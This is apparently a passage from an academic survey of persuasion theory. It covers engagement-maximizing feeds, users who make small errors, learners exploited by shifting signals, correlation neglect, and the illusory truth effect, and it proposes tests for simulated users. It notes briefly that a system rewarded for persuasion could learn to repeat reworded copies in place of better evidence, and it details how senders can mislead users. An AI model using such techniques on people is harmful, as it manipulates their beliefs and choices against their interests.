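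Hébert and Zhong's 2022 version of *Engagement Maximization* works through an example in which the user chooses between two options that are equally likely to be right. Her payoff is 1 if she chooses correctly and −1 if she doesn't, and it falls by 2 for each unit of time. The feed eventually shows her a message that points to one of the options. The more accurate this message is, the rarer it has to be, because it takes more of her limited capacity.

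The table compares four feeds. The net gains in the first two rows come from the 2022 paper, and the other figures follow from its formulas and the results of the 2026 version.

| Feed | Accuracy of the answer | Average time spent | Gain from a better choice | Cost of time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own design | 73% | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Rarer, more accurate answers | 91.6% | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
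| Longest time she will accept | 92.4% | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Her own design mixed with ads | 73% | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |

If the platform profits from all her attention, the third feed is best for it. She stays almost four times as long as she would with a feed she designed herself, and the extra time cancels out everything she gains from a better decision. Hébert and Zhong prove that, in general, the user in their model is no better off with such a feed than if she could get no information. She can't do worse than that, because she could always leave at once and guess.

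She stays because of how the platform times its information. Until the answer arrives, nothing in the feed changes her belief, so she remains at 50%. The answer is always equally likely to arrive in the next moment, so her expected remaining wait is the same as when she started. If it made sense to open the app, it still makes sense to keep scrolling. The time she has already spent plays no part in her reasoning.

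This timing also removes the need for commitment, which the prosecutor required. If the feed made the user more certain than she was at the start, the remaining information would no longer be worth the wait and she would leave. If it made her less certain, she would value the answer more, and the platform would have a reason to change its plan and delay the answer further. Keeping her exactly as uncertain as she was at the start avoids both problems, so the platform has no reason to depart from its plan.

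The fourth feed is best for a platform that profits only from attention to material that doesn't help with the user's decision, such as sponsored posts. It gives her the information she would have chosen for herself, mixed with enough advertising to use up all of her net gain. Her time on the app roughly doubles, but her decision doesn't improve.

The two kinds of platform would produce very different results in a test of users' beliefs. The third feed makes the user more accurate than the feed she would have designed, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would count it as an improvement. The loss of 0.24 appears only when the researcher assigns a value to the user's time and compares the feed with the one she would have designed. The platform doesn't have to hide its method from the user, because explaining it to her would not change the result.

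Hébert and Zhong also find that maximizing engagement makes beliefs more extreme, which the 2022 version calls "belief polarization". The term can mislead, because in this example more extreme beliefs are also more accurate. Suppose two users each receive an independent answer to the same question. With the third feed, they end up on opposite sides 14% of the time, compared with 39% with the feed that users would design. When they do disagree, their beliefs are 85 points apart, compared with 46. But averaged over all pairs, the gap is 12 points, compared with 18.

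The platform can take the whole gain only if it can send sudden, decisive pieces of information. In an example from Hébert and Zhong where beliefs can change only gradually, the user gets the result she would have chosen for herself. A real platform also doesn't know each user's preferences perfectly or control everything she reads. A net gain of zero for the user is therefore a limit to test against, much like the prosecutor's 60%.

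People may also spend hours on an app and feel that they gained little because they give in to temptations they would rather resist. Hébert and Zhong contrast their explanation with this one, from Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), which emphasizes that people's preferences are inconsistent over time. A Bayesian user whose net gain is zero would be indifferent to being locked out of the app, while a user who struggles with temptation might pay for a lock.

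### Five feeds tested on people

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) compared feeds in a controlled experiment. The study attracted wider attention in 2026, when a new version appeared at a computing conference and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced it in *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*.

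In the first stage, 497 people in the United States voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, and three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. People upvoted 57% of posts that agreed with their prior view and 24% of those that disagreed.

In the second stage, 995 other people stated their belief on each topic, saw three posts about it and stated their belief again. Burton and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five feeds:

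- three posts chosen at random
- the posts with the most votes of any kind
- the posts with the most upvotes from the person's own political side (personalized engagement)
- the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes ("bridging")
- posts that the other side upvoted and the person's own side tended to pass over ("intelligence-based" ranking)

People gave the personalized engagement feed the most upvotes and rated its posts the most insightful. Yet it led to the least agreement on matters of opinion and the least accurate forecasts of any feed. If a developer trained a feed with upvotes as the reward, the algorithm would favor this one.

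The alternative feeds had mixed results. To compare two feeds, Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each and recorded how often one group did better than the other. Bridging produced more agreement than personalized engagement in 65% of comparisons, but more than random posts in only 35%. Intelligence-based ranking improved individual accuracy more than random posts did in 80% of comparisons, but more than the feed of posts with the most votes of any kind in only 25%. People nevertheless found the most-voted feed less civil and more emotional than the others. The institute's announcement attributes the harm to high-engagement posts in general, but in the experiment it came from the feed that selected posts by the approval of one's own side.

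The accuracy results rest on just three forecasts, and a post that moved people toward the right answer would have counted against its feed if the event had turned out differently. The comparisons between groups also look more precise than they are. Each feed had about 200 participants, so two groups of 100 from the same feed share about half their members. Burton and colleagues avoid significance tests for this reason, and describe the effects as highly specific to the topic.

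The results for the personalized feed fit the naive Bayesian better than the other user models in this section. She takes three posts chosen by her own side for a fair sample of the arguments. An informed user would have discounted those posts, so the feed would have made less difference. But the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these models. Burton and colleagues don't calculate how far a Bayesian's opinion should have moved, and they don't report telling participants how the feed chose its posts, so trusting the selection may have been an understandable mistake. Confirmation bias could also have produced this pattern, as in the number-rule experiment. Posts that won many upvotes may also have contained better arguments, in which case even an informed user should have responded to them.

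Seeing three posts in a survey is also very different from using a platform for years, and field experiments have had mixed results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* describes one in which altered video recommendations changed what people watched and how much they engaged, but had no significant effect on their political attitudes. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the summary of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, reports a more positive conclusion. The project tested five alternative rankings over six months, using a browser extension to re-rank posts for 9,386 people on three platforms during the 2024 US presidential election.

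A finding of no effect on attitudes is hard to interpret because we would expect it from several kinds of user. An informed Bayesian might have discounted the old feed all along. A naive Bayesian who had used it for years would have such strong beliefs that a few weeks of different posts would hardly change them, and would still follow the accounts that the old feed had suggested. An experimenter would need to track new users from their first day on a platform to distinguish these cases.

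## Users who make small errors or learn by trial

The limits for Bayesian users, such as the prosecutor's 60%, assume that the user always reads the evidence correctly and picks the best action. People and most programs that simulate them don't always do this. The limits would be of little use as benchmarks if slight mistakes by the user let a sender go far past them. Small errors in choosing or updating raise the limits only a little, but a sender can far exceed them with some users who learn from experience.

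### A judge who convicts at 45%

Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, study users who may choose any action whose expected utility is within a fixed margin of the best. Suppose the judge in the courtroom example is willing to convict when the probability of guilt is 45%, although 50% would be correct. At 45%, a conviction is just 45% of the time and an acquittal 55% of the time, so her margin is 0.1. With the prior still at 0.3, the limit on convictions becomes:

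0.3 ÷ 0.45 = 0.667, or about 67%

The prosecutor reaches this limit with an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and about 37 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge then makes 63 just decisions out of 100, fewer than the 70 she would make if she ignored the evidence. Free information can therefore hurt a user who makes small errors, but it can't lower this judge's rate of just decisions by more than her margin of 10 points.

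Her errors can also hurt the prosecutor. If she convicts only when she is at least 55% sure of guilt, the highest conviction rate he can achieve falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.55, or about 55%. A prosecutor who doesn't know this and keeps his original investigation gets no convictions at all, because it leaves her at most 50% sure. Yang and Zhang give a similar example, in which a third of a seller's apples are good. The seller calls every good apple and 49.9% of the bad ones "probably good", and a rational buyer buys whenever she hears this. If she thinks that 32% of the apples are good, rather than 33.3%, she never buys.

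The sender's best rule for a perfect Bayesian can fail when the user makes small errors, even where a more cautious rule would achieve almost as much. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) identifies a natural condition under which a sender can guard against the worst of the user's near-best responses and still get close to the payoff it would get from a perfect Bayesian.

A cautious sender may also need more messages. With a Bayesian user, the sender never needs more messages than there are actions, since each message can recommend one action. In an example from Yang and Zhang, limiting the sender to one message per action halves what it can guarantee. There are two common states, and both the sender and the user want her action to match the state. In a third, very rare state, neither action benefits either of them. The user is so careless that she rules out an action only if it is worse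 by the full amount at stake. With three messages, the sender can reveal the state exactly, and she chooses correctly in both common states. With two, the rare state has to share a message with a common one, and the slight doubt this creates means she may choose wrongly. An experimenter who lets a trained system say only "recommended" or "not recommended" could therefore underestimate what it can do with such users.

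### What an average error is worth

The judge's margin applied to every decision separately. A researcher who tests a simulated user is more likely to know the user's average loss, which is how much worse the user does than if she made the best use of the evidence. Suppose the judge makes one fewer just decision per 100 cases because of her errors.

This gains the prosecutor at most one extra conviction. If the judge convicts 61 defendants, at least 31 of them are innocent, so she gets at least one more case wrong than if she had acquitted everyone. Each further conviction adds at least one error.

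It can cost him far more. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, analyze the same decision problem and derive a formula for what the sender can secure if the user's errors fall in the worst places for him. For an average loss of 0.01, it gives:

0.6 − 2 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.01) + 0.01 = 0.455

When the judge is close to 50% sure of guilt, a mistaken acquittal barely hurts her but loses the prosecutor a whole conviction. His best protection is an investigation that leaves her 57% sure after a "guilty" result, because each mistaken acquittal then uses up more of her allowance for error. Even then, he may get only about 46 convictions.

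### Errors that become rarer as the stakes rise

Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, use a more specific model called quantal response, in which the user picks better actions with higher probability, as the evaluator did when she compared two logs. If p is the judge's belief in guilt, convicting is better than acquitting by 2p − 1, and:

probability of convicting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (2p − 1)))

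With β = 10, the judge convicts half the time when she is 50% sure of guilt and 92% of the time when she is 62% sure.

The prosecutor's original investigation returns "guilty" 60 times and leaves the judge 50% sure that a flagged defendant is guilty, so she now convicts only 30 defendants. The prosecutor does better by flagging about 18 innocent defendants instead of 30. The investigation then returns "guilty" 48 times, and the judge is 62% sure and convicts 44 defendants. Feng and colleagues prove that the sender's best rule reveals more when the user is less rational (when β is smaller), for any choice between two actions where the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state.

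An app can even sell more bad products by telling the buyer how bad each one is. A rational buyer rejects a product whether it is slightly or extremely unsuitable, so the app gains nothing by telling her which. With β = 10, a buyer who makes small errors buys a product that would lose her 0.2 about 12% of the time and one that would lose her 1 almost never. If there are equal numbers of both and the app labels them separately, she buys 6% of the time on average. If the app puts both under one label, she expects to lose 0.6 and buys only 0.25% of the time.

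A sender who doesn't know β can use the rule that works best on a rational user, in the version that reveals each bad state. Feng and colleagues prove that if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, this rule always gets at least half of what the sender could get by knowing β. The prosecutor, for example, gets 30 convictions out of a possible 44. They also prove that no rule can guarantee any fixed share if the payoff does depend on the state, as it does for a video platform whose revenue varies with the video's content.

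Noise can also push a user past the Bayesian limit without any persuasion. If 10 in 100 defendants were guilty, the Bayesian limit on convictions would be 20%, but a judge who decided by tossing a coin would convict 50% whatever the prosecutor did. Researchers who compare a trained system with the limit therefore have to measure how often the user takes the action when there is no message.

### Distorted updating

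A judge who convicts when the probability of guilt is 45% might be overestimating the strength of the evidence and believe the probability is 50%, rather than making a mistake in choosing. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) examines which errors of this kind still allow the standard solution method to work.

Their answer covers every user whose belief is a fixed function of the correct posterior, given her prior. They call this a distortion function. The correct posteriors still average to the prior, because this depends on the evidence and not on the user. The sender can therefore draw the usual graph, with the correct posterior on the horizontal axis and the payoff from the user's action at her distorted belief on the vertical axis. The concave envelope of this graph gives the best achievable payoff.

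Many well-known errors fit this description. A conservative user moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. A user who commits base-rate neglect gives too little weight to her prior. Correlation neglect, in which a user counts messages from one source as independent evidence, does not fit.

For example, take a conservative judge who always moves halfway. To bring her from 30% to 50%, the prosecutor needs evidence that justifies 70%, so he can get at most 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 43%, of defendants convicted. Now take a judge who uses the square root of her prior odds. Her starting odds are 0.65 to 1 instead of 0.43 to 1, and she reaches 50% on evidence that justifies only about 40%. If the prosecutor adapts his investigation to each judge, the results for 100 defendants are:

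| Judge | Correct probability of guilt when she convicts | Convictions | Just decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | 60 | 70 |
| Conservative, moves halfway | 70% | 43 | 87 |
| Underweights her prior | 40% | 76 | 54 |

The conservative judge makes better decisions than the perfect Bayesian, because the prosecutor has to give her better evidence. De Clippel and Zhang similarly find that a customer whose updating is biased against a product may end up better off on average than an unbiased customer. They also prove that when distortion functions are invertible, no ranking of any two of these updating rules holds for every combination of preferences, so Bayes' rule is neither always the best nor always the worst for the sender.

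Large distortions can remove the limit. If a judge ignored her prior completely, a test result that every defendant gets, guilty or not, would move her from 30% to 50%, and the prosecutor could have all 100 convicted. A judge who never updates would stay at 30% and convict nobody.

The calculations so far allow the prosecutor only one investigation. That limit makes no difference with a Bayesian, but Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that in many standard settings a sender gains by giving a conservative user information in steps. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) also studies gradual disclosure to users who don't follow Bayes' rule. For example, the prosecutor's investigation clears 57 innocent defendants beyond doubt, but the conservative judge moves only halfway to zero and still gives each a 15% chance of being guilty. If she hasn't yet ruled,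 he can order a second test that always flags the guilty and flags about 3% of the innocent. A positive result raises her estimate from 15% to 50%, and she convicts about two more innocent people. A chatbot that can send many messages has more chances to do this than the sender of a single report, so a limit calculated for one message may be too low for a conversation with this kind of user.

### Two kinds of regret

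The users discussed so far know, at least roughly, what a message means. Lin and Chen study users who have to learn this by trial. Before each round, the user decides how she will respond to each possible message, based on how earlier rounds turned out. The sender then chooses a disclosure rule, possibly knowing her decisions, and can change the rule every round.

Computer scientists judge such learners by their regret. For each message, regret is how much more the user would have earned by always giving the single best response to that message. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks toward zero over time, whatever the sender does.

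Swap regret is a stricter measure because it also groups the rounds by what the user did. For example, it measures how much better she would have done by not buying in all the rounds where she saw "recommended" and bought, or by buying in all the rounds where she saw it and didn't. In the long run, a no-swap-regret learner has almost nothing to gain from any such change.

Lin and Chen prove that a sender can get close to the Bayesian limit against any no-regret learner by keeping to one well-chosen rule. The sender doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance, since the user learns from experience what the messages mean. They also prove that a sender can't get much more than the limit from a no-swap-regret learner, even if the sender knows her algorithm and changes the rule over time. They prove this by treating each message and the user's response to it as a single, more detailed message.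 Low swap regret means her response to this combined message is nearly the best, so the results for average errors apply. If the judge's swap regret were one just decision per 100 cases, the prosecutor could get at most 61 convictions.

### Exploiting a client who follows past averages

This protection doesn't extend to every no-regret learner. Several standard algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they rarely choose an option that has done clearly worse than another. Lin and Chen construct a case in which a sender does much better against such a learner than against a Bayesian. The case is easier to follow as a story about a broker and a client.

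Each day the market rises or falls with equal probability, and only the broker knows which it will be. The client can bet on a fall, which earns her 0.1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong. She can bet on a rise, which earns or loses 1. Or she can leave her cash with the broker, which earns her nothing. The broker invests any cash she leaves, and gains 2 if the market rises and loses 2 if it falls. Her bets don't affect him. (These payoffs follow Lin and Chen's calculation. Their payoff table has the sender losing 2 when the user makes the equivalent of betting on a rise and the market falls, which would wipe out the gain.)

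The broker can't profit on average from a Bayesian client who knows his rule. If a message makes a rise more likely than a fall, she bets on the rise herself. If it doesn't, he gains nothing on average by investing her cash.

Now suppose the client learns by keeping a total, for each message, of what each option would have earned so far, and choosing the option with the highest total. The broker does the following over 400 days.

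1. For the first 200 days he is honest, and sends "red" before a fall and "green" before a rise. The client learns to bet on a fall after red and on a rise after green.
2. On day 201 he swaps the colors. After red, the client keeps betting on a fall and loses 1 each time. Her total for that bet was only 10, so it is gone after about 10 red days.
3. For the other 90 or so red days she leaves her cash with the broker. Betting on a rise would now win every time, but its total for red days is still negative. The market rises on all of these days, and the broker earns about 180.
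4. After green, she goes on betting on a rise and loses every time, because the 100 she gained earlier isn't used up until the end.

| Message and option | Total after 200 days | Total after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Red, bet on a fall | 10 | −90 |
| Red, bet on a rise | −100 | 0 |
| Green, bet on a fall | −100 | −90 |
| Green, bet on a rise | 100 | 0 |

The broker has made 0.45 a day, compared with a Bayesian limit of zero. The client's gains and losses cancel out, so she has earned nothing. No fixed response to either color would have earned her more over the 400 days, so her regret is zero. Her swap regret is positive, because she would have earned 90 if she had bet on a rise on the 90 red days when she left her cash with the broker. With honest messages throughout, she would have earned 220.

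A naive Bayesian who thought each color had a fixed meaning, and estimated that meaning from all past days, would make the same choices as the client. The client's mistake is a wrong belief about the sender, which she never states because she only keeps totals.

### Users trained by reinforcement learning

Developers usually use average reward to judge a simulated user trained by reinforcement learning, but a user with a high average can still be easier to exploit than a Bayesian. On day 200, the client was earning the most that anyone could. If a developer had stopped her training there and used her to test other senders, she would have kept betting on a fall after red and a rise after green, and a sender who reversed the colors could have made her lose every day. If her training had continued, she would still have been exploited, even though she would have ended with no regret.

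A more informative test is to train a sender against the simulated user and record each message, the user's action and what every other action would have earned. The researcher can group the rounds by message and action and check whether a different action would have earned more in any group. In the broker's case, the researcher would find the 90 red days this way. A good result against one sender is only partial evidence, because Lin and Chen's guarantee requires low swap regret against every strategy a sender could use.

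The guarantee also covers only users who have no private information. Lin and Chen cite earlier work on auctions and other games in which users know something about their own preferences that the other side doesn't. In those games, even a no-swap-regret learner can lose far more than the usual limit allows. Many simulated users have private information of this kind, including any shopper whose tastes the app has to guess.

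## Users who count repeated messages as new evidence

The client in the previous section misread messages because the broker changed what they meant. A user can also go wrong by losing track of which messages are new, even when every message keeps its meaning. Suppose a user thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false. She reads a report that the claim is true, from a source that is right 60% of the time, and an app shows her this report twelve times.

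A Bayesian who knows that it is the same report moves to 60% after the first showing and stays there. The later showings contain the same words whether or not the claim is true, so their likelihood ratio is 1. A user who takes each showing for an independent report multiplies her odds by 1.5 every time:

1.5^12 ≈ 130, so odds of about 130 to 1, or over 99%

The report is still wrong 40% of the time, so over many such claims, this user would be more than 99% sure of the wrong answer in 40% of cases. A Bayesian who models the sender correctly would be that sure of the wrong answer in at most about 1% of cases.

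Counting repeated messages as new evidence is called correlation neglect. De Clippel and Zhang's method for distorted updating can't handle this error, because the correct posterior alone doesn't determine what the user believes. Between the first and twelfth showings of the same message, the correct posterior stays at 60% while her belief rises from 60% to 99%.

### How repetition gives one person more influence

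In a group, correlation neglect gives more influence to people whose views reach others by many routes. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, define persuasion bias as a failure to account for possible repetition in the information one receives. In their model, each person starts with an estimate of an unknown quantity, and the group then talks for many rounds. If everyone regards everyone else's information as equally accurate, the updating rule is:

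new estimate = average of one's own estimate and the latest estimates of the people one listens to

This rule is correct in the first round, when every estimate is new. It is wrong in later rounds, because the estimates people hear then include information they already have.

For example, three neighbors estimate the value of a house, in thousands of euros. Ann listens to Ben, Ben listens to Ann and Carl, and Carl listens to Ann.

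| Round | Ann | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 390 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 345 | 330 | 345 |
| 2 | 337.5 | 340 | 345 |
| Eventually | 340 | 340 | 340 |

The best estimate is 330, the average of the three starting figures. Ben reaches it in round 1, because he has then heard from everyone. In round 2 he hears 345 from both Ann and Carl and moves up to 340, although both are just averages of starting figures he already knew, Ann's 390 and a 300. Carl could also have reached 330, because when he hears Ann's 345, he can work out that Ben told her 300.

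The final figure gives Ann's starting estimate a weight of 4/9, Ben's 3/9 and Carl's 2/9. A person's weight is the sum, over everyone who listens to them (including themselves), of the listener's weight times the share of attention the listener gives them. For Ann, this is:

4/9 × 1/2 + 3/9 × 1/3 + 2/9 × 1/2 = 4/9

Ben and Carl each have one listener besides themselves, but Ben's listener is Ann, and both Ben and Carl listen to her. Ben's opinion therefore travels further than Carl's.

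If Ann stopped listening to Ben and repeated 390 in every round, the same rule would eventually bring Ben and Carl to 390. An advertiser that repeats a claim and never listens to its audience is in Ann's position. Under this rule, repetition can bring people to the speaker's figure but not past it. The user who multiplies her odds at each repetition, by contrast, becomes much more certain than the report justifies.

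*A Model of Persuasion* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2000), an earlier version of the theory, describes such people as acting as though they listened to a representative sample of those with valuable information. The naive users of chatbots and feeds in earlier sections made a similar mistake about the examples and posts they saw.

In *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015) tested the model on groups of four people who exchanged estimates for sixteen rounds. They paid participants for accuracy and showed them a diagram of who listened to whom. In one network, persuasion bias predicts that the four starting estimates will have weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%, whereas a rational group would give each 25%. As participants gained experience, the actual weights came close to the predicted ones. An independent experiment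 by Corazzini and colleagues had found that people who listened to many others were the most influential. But when Brandts and colleagues ran new sessions with that experiment's network, their results again fitted persuasion bias.

The bias doesn't always show in a group's answer. In a second network, the four people sat in a circle and each exchanged estimates with two neighbors. Repetition gave no one extra influence in this network, and the model predicts that everyone's initial estimate gets equal weight. The group's estimates moved toward that equal weighting. An experimenter who tested simulated users only in such a balanced network could wrongly conclude that they handle repetition correctly.

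Repetition can also influence readers through their memory. *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (Sassine, Rahimian and Eckles, 2022) models social media feeds in which messages interfere with each other in the reader's memory, and a sender's influence depends on how often she posts. A reader could then give too much weight to frequent posters even without mistaking a copy for new evidence.

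### A sender with many correlated messages

The neighbors in the example were not trying to exploit each other. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, ask what a sender can achieve by deliberately coordinating messages, and prove that with enough of them the sender can bring the user to any belief it chooses, even a different one for each state of the world. Their result has three main conditions:

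- The sender commits to a rule that determines all the messages together.
- The user knows exactly how accurate each message is on its own, but believes that the messages are independent once the state of the world is given.
- The sender can use as many messages as it likes.

The courtroom example shows how this works when the sender wants the same belief in every state. The judge's prior is 30%, and she convicts at 50%. Suppose the prosecutor commissions one report and has several experts present it, and the judge takes them for independent experts. To reach 50%, she needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 7/3. With ten experts, each copy needs a ratio of only the tenth root of 7/3, about 1.09, so the report can flag far more innocent defendants. Applying Levy and colleagues' formula to 100 defendants gives:

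| Copies of the report | Innocent defendants flagged | Convictions | Just decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 65% | 76 | 54 |
| 10 | 92% | 94 | 36 |
| 100 | 99% | 99 | 31 |

Bayes plausibility still holds for the correct posteriors. With ten copies, the report flags 94% of defendants, and a flagged defendant's correct probability of guilt is about 32%, so the average is 30%, the same as the prior. But the judge acts on her own posterior, which is 50% for each flagged defendant. Her average belief is 47%. The prosecutor can widen the gap between the correct posterior and hers as far as he needs by adding copies, so Bayes plausibility no longer limits how many people she convicts.

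A sender who wants the user to believe the opposite of the truth needs more than copies of one message. A message that favors a claim has to be more common when the claim is true than when it is false, so a sender who only repeats a single message can mislead the user in both states less than half of the time.

To do better, the sender has to make the messages disagree in a controlled way. In an example from Levy and colleagues, the user starts at even odds, and the sender wants her to be at least two-thirds sure of the wrong answer. With one message, it succeeds a third of the time. With ten reports, each right 60% of the time, it can use the following rule:

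- In two-thirds of cases, four reports give the right answer and six give the wrong one.
- In the other third, all ten give the right answer.

Each report on its own is right in 2/3 × 4/10 + 1/3 = 60% of cases, as the user believes. But when six reports favor the wrong answer and four favor the right one, she multiplies the odds on the wrong answer by 1.5 twice and becomes 69% sure of it. The sender misleads her this way two-thirds of the time. With 1,000 reports, each right 51% of the time, the same construction would mislead her in about 96% of cases.

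A Bayesian who knew the rule would never be wrong, because the minority is always right when the ten reports split six to four, and unanimous reports are always correct. The user's loss therefore comes entirely from her belief that the reports are independent. An auditor who checked the accuracy of each source separately would find nothing wrong.

Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case, partly because the user perceives no correlation at all between the messages. A little suspicion can make a large difference when the messages are plain copies. Suppose the user who sees one report twelve times starts with a 1% probability that all the messages are copies. Twelve independent reports with 60% accuracy would all agree only about once in 456 times, so she ends up 82% sure that they are copies and only 67% sure of the claim, instead of over 99%. This suspicion wouldn't help her against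 the ten coordinated reports, because their six-to-four split rules out plain copying and looks much like what independent sources would produce.

### People who double-count a shared source

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people make this mistake when they know exactly where their information comes from. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. The second group could recover the original estimates with simple arithmetic, so both groups had the same information.

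In one task, the four computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who averaged these would count computer A's 12 several times and answer 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The true number was 10, so double-counting happened to bring people closer to the truth in this task. In nine of the ten tasks, the groups' answers differed significantly in the direction expected from correlation neglect.

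Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's neglect from 0, for someone who fully accounted for the shared source, to 1, for someone who ignored it. Most people scored near 0 or 1. The median was 0.68 in the main experiment and 0.65 when they tripled the stakes. Their appendix reports lower medians, 0.24 and 0.39, in two other versions of the experiment with the same kind of correlated information, so the typical size of the error is less certain than its existence.

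The number of messages also matters. With two computers and only one average to correct, the median fell to zero. When three intermediaries reported on the same two computers, it rose to 0.25, although the arithmetic was the same. Another version drew participants' attention to the difference between the original estimates and the averages by having them work with both, and the vast majority gave the rational answer. People seem able to correct for a shared source once they notice the problem, but more messages make it harder to notice.

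In this experiment, double-counting made answers vary too much but not in any consistent direction, because computer A's estimate was as likely to be too high as too low. A sender who controlled computer A could push all the errors in the same direction.

### Familiar statements seem truer

Repetition can also raise belief without any inference about sources. In experiments on the illusory truth effect, people read a list of statements, such as trivia or news headlines, and later tend to rate those statements as truer than new ones. The usual explanation is that people process a statement more easily when they have seen it before, and take this ease as a sign of truth. Another explanation, compatible with the first, is that repetition strengthens the connections in memory between the things a statement mentions.

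*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali et al., 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies reported suspiciously large effects, which suggests that some weaker results remained unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimate that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average repeated statement gets a higher rating than about 64% of new ones. The effect varied widely between studies. Ye and colleagues had some concerns about the risk of bias in 139 of the 182, mostly because researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance.

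Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. In the first, the average truth rating a week later was 4.49 out of 6 for repeated statements and 3.76 for new ones. In both experiments, ratings kept rising with more showings, but the second showing added the most and each later one added less. This pattern could still fit a user who counts each showing as new evidence. If she multiplies her odds by 1.5 each time, the probability she assigns to the statement also rises by smaller and smaller steps as it approaches 100%.

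Messages from an unreliable source offer a better way to distinguish counting repeats as new evidence from the effect of familiarity. If a source is right only half the time, each of its reports has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a user who counts every showing as new evidence would not change her belief. Familiarity could still change it. Hassan and Barber cite earlier work that found the illusory truth effect even though researchers had told participants that the source was unreliable. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, note that repetition makes advertising claims seem truer, although advertising is an untrustworthy source. This evidence is only suggestive, because participants may still have thought that an unreliable source was right more often than not.

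The remedies differ as well. Enke and Zimmermann's participants improved when the set-up drew their attention to the shared source. For the illusory truth effect, what people do when they first see a statement matters more. Bell and colleagues found no effect when people focused on accuracy, and Ye and colleagues suggest encouraging people to judge a statement's truth at that first viewing. Ye and colleagues also describe earlier research in which labeling a statement "false" eliminated the effect, while labeling it "disputed" had little impact.

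### When repetition is good evidence

A defender of these users can reply that repetition often does carry information. If three witnesses who haven't spoken to each other give the same account, the second and third accounts are new evidence. Even one source can provide evidence by repeating itself. Suppose a newspaper repeats a story the next day 80% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false, because some false stories are discredited overnight. The repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, so a reader who was 60% confident in the story should become 67% confident. A company that pays to repeat a claim may likewise be showing that it expects the claim to survive scrutiny. How easily people process a statement can also be a reasonable cue to its truth because, as Hassan and Barber point out, the two often go together in the real world.

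To exclude this defense, an experimenter must ensure that repetition carries no information and that participants know it. Enke and Zimmermann used computers, whose repetition couldn't reflect confidence or independent checking. They explained how the computers and intermediaries produced every number, and admitted only people who correctly answered all the questions about this process. The answers from the group that saw the four original estimates show what people would conclude from the same information without the repetition.

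In other experiments, counting repeated messages as new evidence is easier to defend as rational. Hassan and Barber rotated which statements they repeated, so repetition was unrelated to truth, and they told participants that some statements would appear more than once. But they don't report telling participants that the choice of which statements to repeat was arbitrary. In Brandts and colleagues' experiment, participants could see the whole network, but each had to guess how sensibly the other three were updating their beliefs.

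### Sending the same message again

An experimenter can test a simulated user for these errors by sending it the same message again and seeing whether its belief moves. The user starts at even odds, reads a report from a source that it knows to be right 60% of the time, and states its belief. Separate copies of the user then receive different second messages:

| Second message | Bayesian user | User who counts every message | User who trusts familiar claims |
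|---|---|---|---|
| A new, independent report that agrees | 69% | 69% | 69% or more |
| The first report again, marked as the same | 60% | 69% | Above 60% |

The experimenter needs the independent report because a user that never changes its mind would also stay at 60% when it saw the first report again. The experimenter should also ask one copy for its belief a second time without sending it anything new, since the question alone may change a language model's answer.

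An experimenter can distinguish users who count every message as evidence from users who trust familiar claims by repeating a report and telling them that its answer was chosen by a coin toss. A Bayesian user and a user who counts every message will both stay at 50%, however often they see the report, while a user who trusts familiar claims will increasingly believe it. If the user's belief changes the first time they see the report, they are responding to the assertion itself rather than to repetition.

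A simulated user that ignores one exact copy of a report may still count reworded copies as new evidence. To test this, the experimenter can attribute reworded versions to one outlet, then three, then ten, and note in each version that it relies on the same original source. If the user's belief rises with the number of outlets, a system rewarded for persuading the user can learn to produce more copies instead of better evidence.

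## Users whose choices depend on wording

The users in the previous section mistook copies of a message for new evidence, but wording can change a user's choice even when the user believes the same facts either way. Framing is a change in wording or presentation that leaves the facts the same, and a framing effect is the resulting change in the user's choice. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) describe such effects as violations of invariance, the requirement that preferences stay the same regardless of how the options are described.

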